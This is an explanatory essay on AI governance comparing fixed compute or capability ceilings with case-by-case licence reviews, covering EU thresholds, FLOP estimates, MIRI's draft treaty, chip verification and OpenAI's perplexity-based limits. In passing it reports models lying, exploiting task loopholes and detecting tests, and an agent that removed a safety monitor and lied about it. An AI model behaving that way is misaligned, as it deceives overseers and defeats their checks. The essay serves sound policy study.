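# Fixed ceilings or later licence reviews: when AI governance should decide how capable a model may be

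## What is decided, and at which point in a model's life

Governments and AI developers disagree about when to decide how capable an AI model may become. The decision could be made years ahead, through a limit in a law, treaty or enforceable schedule, or one model at a time, when a developer asks permission to train, use or release it. The open questions are which of these decisions should be final, if either should, and whether an early limit leaves anything to decide when the developer later asks permission.

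The dispute is mostly about frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. A developer plans such a model, finds or builds the computers, trains it in two different phases, uses it in-house, and then sells it, after which many people outside the company use it. An authority could step in at any of these points, but the evidence available to it ranges from planning figures at the start to records of actual harm once the model is in wide use.

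### From the plan to the public

Before training begins, the developer chooses the model's size, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a network stores what it has learned), decides how much text and code to train on, and reserves chips. A ceiling already applies at this planning stage. It is an advance limit on training or use that no review of the particular model can lift, so a developer who means to obey it never schedules a run that would exceed it.

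In Europe, the first duty also arises at this stage. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask the developer to estimate the total before the main training run begins and, if the estimate is above this threshold, to notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer does not need permission to proceed with the training.

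Data centres need land, power and chips, and investors pay for them before there is any model to test. At that stage, regulators can still count the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point to a 2023 US executive order, since revoked by President Trump, that required owners of computing clusters above a certain speed to report them, whatever they meant to run on them.

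Pretraining is the long computation in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text and code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, argues that pretraining produces the model's intelligence and that later methods mostly harness it. The Commission dates a model's life from the start of pretraining and treats anything the developer does to the model afterwards as work on the same model. A ceiling on computation applies here in its simplest form, because the developer has to stop when the total number of operations reaches the limit. A permit can also be required just before pretraining. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, describes a 2024 American proposal to require developers of the largest models to submit a safety plan and obtain a permit before training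 or deployment.

After pretraining, developers train the model further on narrower data, reward it for good answers and have it practise with tools. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that this phase usually took around 1% as much computation as pretraining, and 14% in the largest case that they knew of. They put the benefit at up to the equivalent of 5 to 20 times more training computation. The 1% estimate is no longer safe to rely on because it predates reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. The gains have been very large. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's data as showing that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from this phase, with little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A ceiling on pretraining alone would have allowed most of that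 progress.

Before a model is released, the developer's staff may use it to write code or run experiments, perhaps for its successor. A review at release comes too late to cover this internal deployment. It is unclear how far the European rules apply to it. The European Commission expects developers to assess risks from pretraining onwards, but the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

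Most people probably think of a licence as permission to release a model. An authority examines the model before the developer offers it through a website or programming interface, or publishes it for download. A licence review is a case-by-case decision of this kind, and it can also cover training or internal use. By the time of release, the authority finally has evidence to examine. This includes capability evaluations, which test what the model can do, including dangerous tasks, and perhaps a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Four US senators have proposed licensing at release.

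Liability is decided after a model's release, once someone has suffered harm and a court considers whether the developer took reasonable care. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that courts could treat the scale of training as evidence that a harm was foreseeable. Liability rules don't prohibit anything in advance, but a developer who fears a lawsuit will presumably consider that risk when planning the model.

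### Ceilings, triggers and the two senses of "ex ante"

A ceiling and a trigger threshold can be the same number. A developer may continue past a trigger threshold but takes on duties (reporting, testing, and guarding the model against theft), whereas it may not go past a ceiling.

Europe's 10^25 threshold is a trigger: a model that crosses it becomes subject to extra duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment of the Act in July 2026 left those duties in place. The threshold is fairly soft, because a developer may argue that its model does not match the most advanced models even though it exceeds 10^25. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply, but it can still classify the same model as a systemic risk later, on other criteria.

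An argument for a threshold that triggers closer review is easily mistaken for an argument for a ceiling. Heim and Koessler make perhaps the fullest case for thresholds on training computation, but they argue for them as triggers. They want the threshold to identify models that deserve a closer look, and they say outright that it should not, by itself, generally determine which safeguards a developer must eventually adopt. They would allow precautionary measures at the threshold, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. Someone who wants to ban models above a threshold needs further reasons.

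Some proposals would set real ceilings. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions schemes that close a top tier to almost everyone. One version exempts a multinational safety consortium, and another exempts developers with strong evidence that their model is safe. The second exemption amounts to a licence review. More recently, Pachocki proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backs the idea, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. Pachocki named no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out. If developers did bind themselves this way, the limit would be a ceiling, because they could lift it by improving their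 monitoring but not by producing reassuring test results for one model.

Lawyers call such measures "ex ante" if they come before a given event and "ex post" if they come after it. Relative to harm, a licence is ex ante, because the authority rules on the model before anybody gets hurt, whereas liability is ex post. The same licence is ex post relative to a ceiling that a legislature adopted years earlier. It is often ex post relative to training as well, since the authority may review a finished model before its release. From here on, "ex ante" refers to the ceiling and "ex post" to the licence review, even where the review comes before training.

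### Counting operations before they happen

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP per second, which is easily confused with FLOP, measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of the Nvidia A100, a chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

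For large language models of the "dense" type, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the European Commission accepts a well-known approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from adding the operations in the forward and backward passes. Running one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more.

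Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the European threshold of 10^25 and far below the 10^26 in the revoked US order. Training a 400-billion-parameter model on the same data takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and just over a third of the US one. With this much data, a model reaches the European threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model would also reach it if trained on roughly 24 trillion tokens. The Commission tolerates a 30% error in these estimates, which is too small to move either of the first two models across a threshold.

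A developer can check the result against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the fraction of peak speed they reach. The Commission's worked example uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip and assumes the chip reaches half of that in practice. At that rate, 20,000 chips would need about six weeks for the 400-billion-parameter run. The developer can make the estimate in advance because it has to plan everything in either calculation before the run starts.

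There is more disagreement about which compute to count than about how to count it. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, partly because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly and would have to keep re-measuring. The AI Act counts compute meant to improve the model before deployment. If a developer generates 100 artificial samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the data is public. The Act excludes compute for safety testing, for failed experiments whose results the developer discards, and for training a "parent" model whose abilities the developer then passes on to a new one, a technique called distillation. That last exclusion seems significant, since much of a model's ability can come from compute that isn't included in its own total.

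### Why capability resists the same arithmetic

No comparable formula gives a model's abilities. A model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen, falls smoothly as compute rises, but its abilities improve less evenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites GPT-3, an OpenAI model whose smaller versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until, at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, scores jumped well above chance. Some researchers reply that the jump is an artefact of all-or-nothing marking, and that a finer scale would show steady improvement. They may be right about the scale, but what often matters is whether the model gets the whole task right, as in arithmetic and presumably in a cyberattack.

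In recent figures, OpenAI puts the log-perplexity of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and that of GPT-4 at about 0.91, and says that below 0.8 it saw what it calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Pachocki stresses that it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which level, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them. Step-by-step reasoning also greatly increases what a model can do without changing its perplexity, a weakness of the measure that Pachocki acknowledges in a passage quoted in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*.

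Forecasts of capability are much less reliable than the product of three numbers, but they have some value. The European Commission will consider predicted benchmark scores from a developer who contests a model's classification.

### Compute, capability and risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) separates thresholds by what they measure and what they are for. A compute threshold concerns an input to training. A capability threshold concerns what the model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network without help. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might require that the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage with the model rise by no more than a set number of percentage points.

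Other industries have long used risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Nobody can yet estimate the risk from an AI model nearly reliably enough to apply thresholds like these. Compute is easy to calculate but only loosely connected to harm. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, rely mainly on the capability thresholds for actual decisions, and use compute to identify models for scrutiny.

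A legislature could make any of these measures a trigger or a ceiling, but they take effect at different points in a model's life. A compute ceiling can stop a training run before it starts. A capability ceiling will mostly take effect after training, because until then nobody can be sure that the model exceeds it. Someone still has to test the model, so even a capability ceiling fixed by treaty depends on work much like a licence review.

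An early decision might make that review a formality in two ways. Preclusion is a rule that a later authority may not reopen what an earlier stage has settled, so a model under the ceiling has in effect already passed. Momentum is the pressure on the authority to approve a model because, by the time of the review, money has been spent and expectations have formed. It can arise without any rule.

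## The case for a fixed ceiling on compute

Supporters of a compute ceiling want governments to stop the most dangerous training runs before they begin, because they doubt that anyone could safely act on what they learn about a finished model's capabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made an early and well-known call in 2023 for a worldwide ceiling that would be lowered over the years as training methods improved. Two years later, four MIRI researchers wrote a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They propose holding back artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, until someone knows how to build it safely, which they think could take decades.

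### Why stop a model before it exists

The drafters, a team at MIRI, would rather limit what models can do than how much computation goes into them. But their post explaining the numbers says that a limit on abilities would take effect too late, when a dangerous model might already exist. Forecasts from smaller runs aren't a reliable way to see the danger coming, because the "scaling laws" behind them, which predict a model's loss from its pretraining compute, hold only while algorithms and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly. Nobody knows, then, how many operations it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. The team compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the right response is to brake hard. The argument also needs a reason to think the danger is real, since a driver who wasn't convinced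 there was a cliff would presumably just slow down.

Scher and colleagues base their case for a fixed ceiling on how developers make AI. Training adjusts up to trillions of numerical weights automatically, and nobody can read a model's goals from those weights or write goals into them by hand. Current models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts to stop them. A much more capable system with the same faults might permanently take control from humans. Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive the other large risks, such as AI-assisted wars and engineered diseases, but would get no second attempt after losing control to AI. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task. The survey measures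 how worried researchers are, not the risk itself. The argument would still hold at a considerably lower figure, as long as the harm is permanent and the chance is far above what regulators of nuclear power or aviation would accept.

Stopping early also makes enforcement easier. Once a model that can cause a catastrophe exists, authorities need more intrusive monitoring, because they have to watch everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are free to download and can't be recalled, so the draft treaty doesn't try to stop people from using them.

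The authors reject licensing as the main safeguard because, to license a superhuman system, an authority would need some way to tell whether it will behave as intended. They say nobody knows how to make such a system share human values, and that regulators and standards bodies are no better placed than developers.

Outsiders can check a ceiling on compute without understanding the model, because they only need to count operations. *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) compares AI chips to enriched uranium. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at roughly human level in all areas.) The chips for a large training run are scarce, expensive and very hard to make, whereas software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily. Chips can also carry locks based on cryptographic keys. A chip could stop after a set number of operations until a government or manufacturer renewed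 its permission, or it could refuse to connect to any chip that isn't on an approved list. An inspector could check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a signed message, since no signal travels faster than light.

Scher and colleagues are less confident in these locks. They think current chips are not secure enough and expect robust locks to take another two to five years to develop, so their treaty starts with inspectors inside the data centres.

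### Four proposals, a thousandfold apart

At least four proposals set a numerical ceiling. Scher and colleagues choose 10^24 FLOP. According to a comparison in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) sets the ceiling at 10^25 and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) sets it at 10^27. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) also starts at 10^27.

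| Proposal | Ceiling on total compute | Approval, licence or reports from | Ceiling on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training of older models | 10^22 FLOP; clusters above 16 H100s | none |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none listed | none listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^19 FLOP/s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP; 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s |

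For a dense model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a compute ceiling of 10^24 FLOP allows about 11 billion parameters, and a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP allows about 11 trillion.

The third column mixes several kinds of duty. Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^25 FLOP as a licensing level for both Miotti and Aguirre, but Aguirre's provision on compute accounting only requires developers to report the operations they use from that level, at first through good-faith quarterly estimates and later with cryptographic proof. ControlAI, the campaign organisation that Miotti founded, does want licences. Its policy brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would require a training licence from 10^25 FLOP and a separate licence for data centres and cloud providers above 10^17 FLOP per second. Those providers would have to know their customers and track their hardware. Anyone who builds on a licensed model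 would need a third kind of licence, which the regulator would grant automatically unless the changes made the model significantly more capable. The brief relies on these licences and on bans on particular capabilities, and has no 10^27 FLOP ceiling.

The ceilings differ mainly because they are meant to prevent different things. Aguirre aims his at runaway superintelligence, and 10^27 was more than any developer had used when he wrote. He concedes that a compute limit is a blunt tool and that, unless it is quite low, it probably won't prevent a human-level system that could disrupt society. For that danger he relies on regulation and on strict liability, under which the developer pays for harm whether or not it was careless. The liability would apply to systems that combine great capability, autonomy and generality, but a developer with a convincing safety case could avoid it. His compute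 limits cover the use of a model as well as its training. Without the speed limit, the owner of a permitted model could run it on as many chips as they could afford.

Scher and colleagues want to stop well before human-level AI, because a system that could automate AI research might lead quickly to superintelligence. Their ceiling is below the compute used for DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), two freely downloadable models from 2025. A training run that reaches the ceiling costs around a million dollars. MIRI says neither model was dangerous in the relevant sense. The team still set the ceiling low, partly because it expects a treaty to take one or two years to come into force, and by then better algorithms will get more out of the same compute. A reader replied to the post that the EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times higher, and that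 California's SB 53 defines a frontier model at 10^26 FLOP. The ceiling would therefore forbid models that fall below both laws' compute thresholds for extra requirements. The reader was sympathetic, but expected politicians to object.

All four ceilings are guesses about where the danger begins, and both Aguirre and the MIRI team want theirs to be adjustable. The gap between the ceilings is still a problem for the argument, because someone persuaded that a ceiling is necessary has very little to go on in choosing one. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a thousandfold difference equals a little over six years of progress in algorithms.

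### How the draft treaty would work

Scher and colleagues give their treaty two governing bodies. An Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, makes policy by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body does the daily work under a director-general, whom the council appoints for four years. Scher and colleagues want almost every country to join eventually, and their treaty would deny AI chips to countries that stay out.

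Each government first has 120 days to find every cluster on its territory with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it into a facility known to the technical body. It then submits a register of the chips' location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where it has them, and updates the register at least every 90 days. Foreign inspectors may watch the process and check the inventory. Owners keep their chips, although the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely. Moving chips later requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval.

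The technical body also tracks new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. If it cannot monitor a factory, that factory has to stop making AI chips. Most AI chips come from Taiwan, whose disputed status makes a treaty awkward. Nuclear inspections offer a precedent, because Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

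Inspectors then check what the registered chips are doing. They can install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun a declared job to check the declaration. They can also use the fact that, with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference (running a finished model) does. A data centre with slow cables can therefore serve customers but can't easily train a large model. If inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, the operator has to switch them off.

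Under the treaty, nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Models that predate the treaty have a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for further training, since people could otherwise keep improving a powerful old model. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total operations before it starts. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China must both approve in writing, and either side can refuse or demand changes. The technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying.

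This is a licence review beneath a ceiling. The reviewers have real power, but only over runs that the drafters expect to be fairly harmless, and they can't approve a general-purpose model above the ceiling however good the evidence for it. The technical body can make exceptions to the ceiling for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars, unless the United States or China objects.

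Developers need no permission below 10^22 FLOP, and the limit of 16 unregistered chips follows from that threshold. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 works in an 8-bit number format, which doubles its usual peak speed, and achieves half of the doubled peak in practice. Each chip then performs about 989 trillion operations per second, and 16 chips perform about 1.58 × 10^16.

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16 per second) ≈ 632,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

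Someone with an unregistered cluster worth about $500,000 in 2025 could pass the approval level in a week, but would need two years to reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, which is a hundred times higher.

The technical body can propose new thresholds at any time. In an emergency, the director-general can change one immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and each council member has a veto. This procedure would tend to favour the government that is less worried about AI, a bias the authors do not discuss. When the two governments disagree, the old threshold stays in place, and it becomes more permissive as algorithms improve.

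The treaty also restricts research, partly to slow the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. By one estimate, that amount falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP next year could match one of 3 × 10^24 FLOP this year, and inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A wholly different approach to AI might barely need specialised chips.

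The treaty therefore restricts work on better training methods for general-purpose models, on training spread across scattered chips, and on faster AI chips or new ways of making them. Governments may not fund, teach or publish whatever the technical body prohibits, although research on narrow applications such as drug discovery stays legal. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but say they see no alternative. By their own account, a ceiling on compute does not hold for long unless governments also control what scientists may study.

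### Whether rivals could cheat

Any country that obeyed a ceiling while its rivals ignored it would lose its lead and gain little safety. Scher and colleagues accept this, and estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They estimate that a deal between the two countries without worldwide enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught up. But they argue that governments can verify a ceiling without trusting each other, as they have verified limits on nuclear and chemical weapons.

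Two papers from 2026 examine how far that is true. The doubts they raise deserve some weight because both have authors who favour a halt. Koopmanschap also co-wrote the 10^25 proposal, and Scher led the 10^24 one.

Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could control chips in declared facilities because, as a last resort, they can cut the power. They also expect inspectors to be able to track new chips, because so few companies can make them. Only ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced circuits, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the leading processors, and three companies produce the fast memory that AI chips need.

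Finding chips that are already hidden is much harder. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building, so satellites can usually detect it. The coolers for 1,000 chips resemble those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed every smaller one. Sales records help but leave many chips untraced. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. They would not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government actively concealed the site.

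The implications of these figures depend heavily on the ceiling. On the assumptions behind the seven-day estimate, 1,000 hidden H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, and 10,000 would do it in little more than a day. The 10,000 chips would need more than three years to pass 10^27. Satellites could therefore help considerably in enforcing the ceiling that Aguirre and Miotti want, but would be of little use in enforcing the one in the draft treaty. MIRI acknowledges that ease of monitoring favours higher thresholds, but says it chose not to give this much weight. It also says that inspectors probably couldn't reliably detect clusters as small as 16 chips.

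Restrictions on research are even harder to check. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the new algorithms behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips. If it borrowed time on a registered cluster, inspectors reading the training code might notice an unfamiliar method.

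Scher lists 28 measures. Governments could use several of them now, including rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, ordinary intelligence work, and signed statements from several employees that their company is doing nothing forbidden. For known AI companies, he has most hope for automated checks of code and of what people ask models to do, but these need more development. A law would also deter most researchers, because they don't want to go to prison. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

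Scher's hardest case is also the secret data centre, and the problem gets worse as AI improves. A covert project now needs chips and rare experts, and an expert could inform on it. If models become able to do the research themselves, the project will need only the chips. Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify such restrictions.

Some gaps are political. Koopmanschap and Barten did not model how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or what should happen once someone detects a violation. The draft treaty allows surprise inspections, up to 20 a year in any one country, and the host must open a suspected site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory, leaving the other to rely on spying. The Chemical Weapons Convention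 is stricter, since it gives the host no right to refuse a surprise inspection, but according to Scher no state has ever requested one.

Arms control precedents only partly support the case for a fixed ceiling. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues say that even one superintelligence built outside the agreement would be comparable to a mass nuclear exchange. By that standard, an AI treaty that worked only as well as the Non-Proliferation Treaty would fail. Supporters can reasonably answer that a secret project with few chips and few researchers would move slowly, and that the delay is worth having. But this defends the AI treaty as a way to delay superintelligence, which is a weaker aim than the one in its title.

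The United States and China appear to have shown little interest in a ceiling so far. Scher and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt, and in June 2026 Scher still described such an agreement as a future possibility. The drafters therefore suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and adding the prohibitions later if political support grows.

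### Who would hold the power

Critics also fear that governments might misuse the tools of enforcement. Scher and colleagues admit that a state could abuse centralised chips, monitored training runs and lists of researchers. In his later paper, Scher includes political repression and the suppression of legitimate research among the risks, and says some of his 28 measures would need extremely careful design.

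They reply that the present course is worse, because if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts nuclear research, and that narrow legal powers and shared international control would limit abuse. The strength of this argument depends on how close superintelligence is. If it is a few years away, monitoring a data centre is a small burden. If it is many decades away or impossible, governments would gain new powers while the public gained little protection.

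Aguirre's version, in *Keep the Future Human*, is less demanding. He says that oversight could consist of usage readings from the chips, without access to anyone's data or models, and that only a handful of large companies would need to cooperate. He grants that within a country this "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation", but he prefers it to a merger between governments and AI companies that would give the state control of the models themselves.

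He can regulate more lightly because his ceiling is a thousand times higher. The draft treaty covers much smaller runs. If a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, one of 10^22 costs roughly ten thousand, and under the treaty a university in Brazil would need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors to start it.

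## The case for a fixed ceiling on capability

The draft treaty covers even a ten-thousand-dollar training run because its drafters expect better algorithms to get more out of the same number of operations every year. Other people who want limits conclude from the same trend that the limit should be on what a model can do, however its developer got there, rather than on operations. An employee of METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, said in a personal comment reproduced by thezvi that much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which a measure of compute alone misses.

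Pachocki expects efficiency to matter even more soon. He thinks AI could produce a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027, according to The Free Press Journal, and he bases this on what happened in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems for over a year when, after an upgrade, they began answering long-standing questions one after another. AI may make similar discoveries in deep learning, where researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years. Pachocki expects AI to speed up safety research too, but probably not enough to keep pace with these advances.

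A compute ceiling would do little to limit models that improved in this way, but a capability ceiling would cover them if someone can measure capability by a method that rival developers accept.

### How well a model predicts code

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed using log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. To calculate it, a developer runs the model on text that it has not trained on and records, at each token, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

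log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2. The log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69) ÷ 3, or about 0.92, and the perplexity is about 2.5. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between two and a half equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token in the text a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

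OpenAI took its measurements on a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the score at which the mathematical results began and the range in which Pachocki expects further abilities. The perplexities below assume a natural logarithm, the usual convention in machine learning.

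| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A more recent model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | further abilities, as yet unknown |

The steps are small, but they compound because they apply to every token. For a typical 1,000-token file from the snapshot, the model at 0.76 gives the actual text a probability about 10^65 times higher than GPT-4 does. The score also measures compression, because a program that predicts a text better needs fewer bits to store it. This is why Pachocki calls a pretrained model a compressor. GPT-3.5's score corresponds to about 1.43 bits per token, and a score of 0.76 to about 1.10.

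Pachocki prefers this measure to ordinary benchmarks partly because benchmarks stop being useful as models improve. Most of today's tests would have been pointless for GPT-2, and GPT-4 had more or less mastered the tests from GPT-2's day. Predicting held-out text doesn't have this problem, so one scale can cover many generations of models.

Developers can also use the measure early. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, answered Pachocki on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. This partly addresses the MIRI team's complaint that limits on ability take effect too late. A developer can score a model at intervals during training and stop when it reaches the limit, so the forbidden model is never built. But the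 developer still can't tell whether the limit is set at the right level.

### What would lift the first limit

Under Pachocki's plan, developers would stay above an agreed score until they reached a monitoring milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. These monitors check the intermediate steps that reasoning models write out before answering for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki expects current auditing methods to get worse because models increasingly detect when someone is testing or training them. In October, The Vanguard USA reports, OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on its GPT-6 Astra model had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it.

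Other limits would follow the first, each with its own condition. Pachocki hasn't said where the first should be, but his figures suggest a score slightly above 0.70 if the aim is to have better monitoring before the next group of abilities appears. However, the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is only his forecast, and the earlier record gives little reason to trust such forecasts. Yudkowsky commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on this scale, and Pachocki more or less agrees. Supporters of a ceiling can say that this is why developers should stop early. But a dangerous ability could also appear at 0.74, and a limit at 0.70 would not prevent it.

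The milestone is vague too. "A successor" to today's monitors could mean anything from a modest upgrade to a method that reliably reads a model's intentions, and Pachocki doesn't say how well it would have to work.

### What the score misses

Pachocki lists four weaknesses of log-perplexity himself, in a passage that Mint reprints. Other people have raised most of them as well.

The most damaging objection is that the score misses the gains from reasoning. Because OpenAI's score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a limit set a little below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed the company's early reasoning models. Pachocki's account of how models work suggests the reply that GPT-4 could already reason usefully and later training mainly brought that ability out. On this view, a limit on pretraining also limits how much ability later training can bring out. That may be true in the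 long run, but developers kept getting more ability out of roughly the same base for years, and nobody knows how much more they can get out of their current models. Pachocki would use perplexity together with other measurements, and a limit on reasoning would have to rely almost entirely on those others.

Scores from different laboratories are also hard to compare, an objection that Microsoft's head of AI has raised, according to PYMNTS. One reason is that developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, but the second model's tokenizer splits it into 10% fewer tokens. If the first model scores 0.76, the second scores 0.84, because the same total error is spread over fewer tokens. This difference doesn't reflect ability, but it is more than half of the gap between 0.76 and GPT-4's 0.91.

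The problem may even affect OpenAI's own curve, because the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admitted it held out only a small amount of data.

Dividing the total error by characters instead of tokens would correct for differences between tokenizers. Differences in training data are harder to correct for. OpenAI's models were presumably trained on plenty of code in the company's house style, so a rival's model could look weaker on the OpenAI snapshot than it is. Pachocki believes that developers can find a transferable measure if they commit to transparency. An independent body could keep a secret test set, but every developer would have to let it run their raw pretrained models. For now, thezvi is content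 to track how the score changes between models from the same company. Kaplan has made that possible for Anthropic by publishing its loss curve, which falls over time as OpenAI's does. But without a shared scale, the "common limit" would be a different number at each company.

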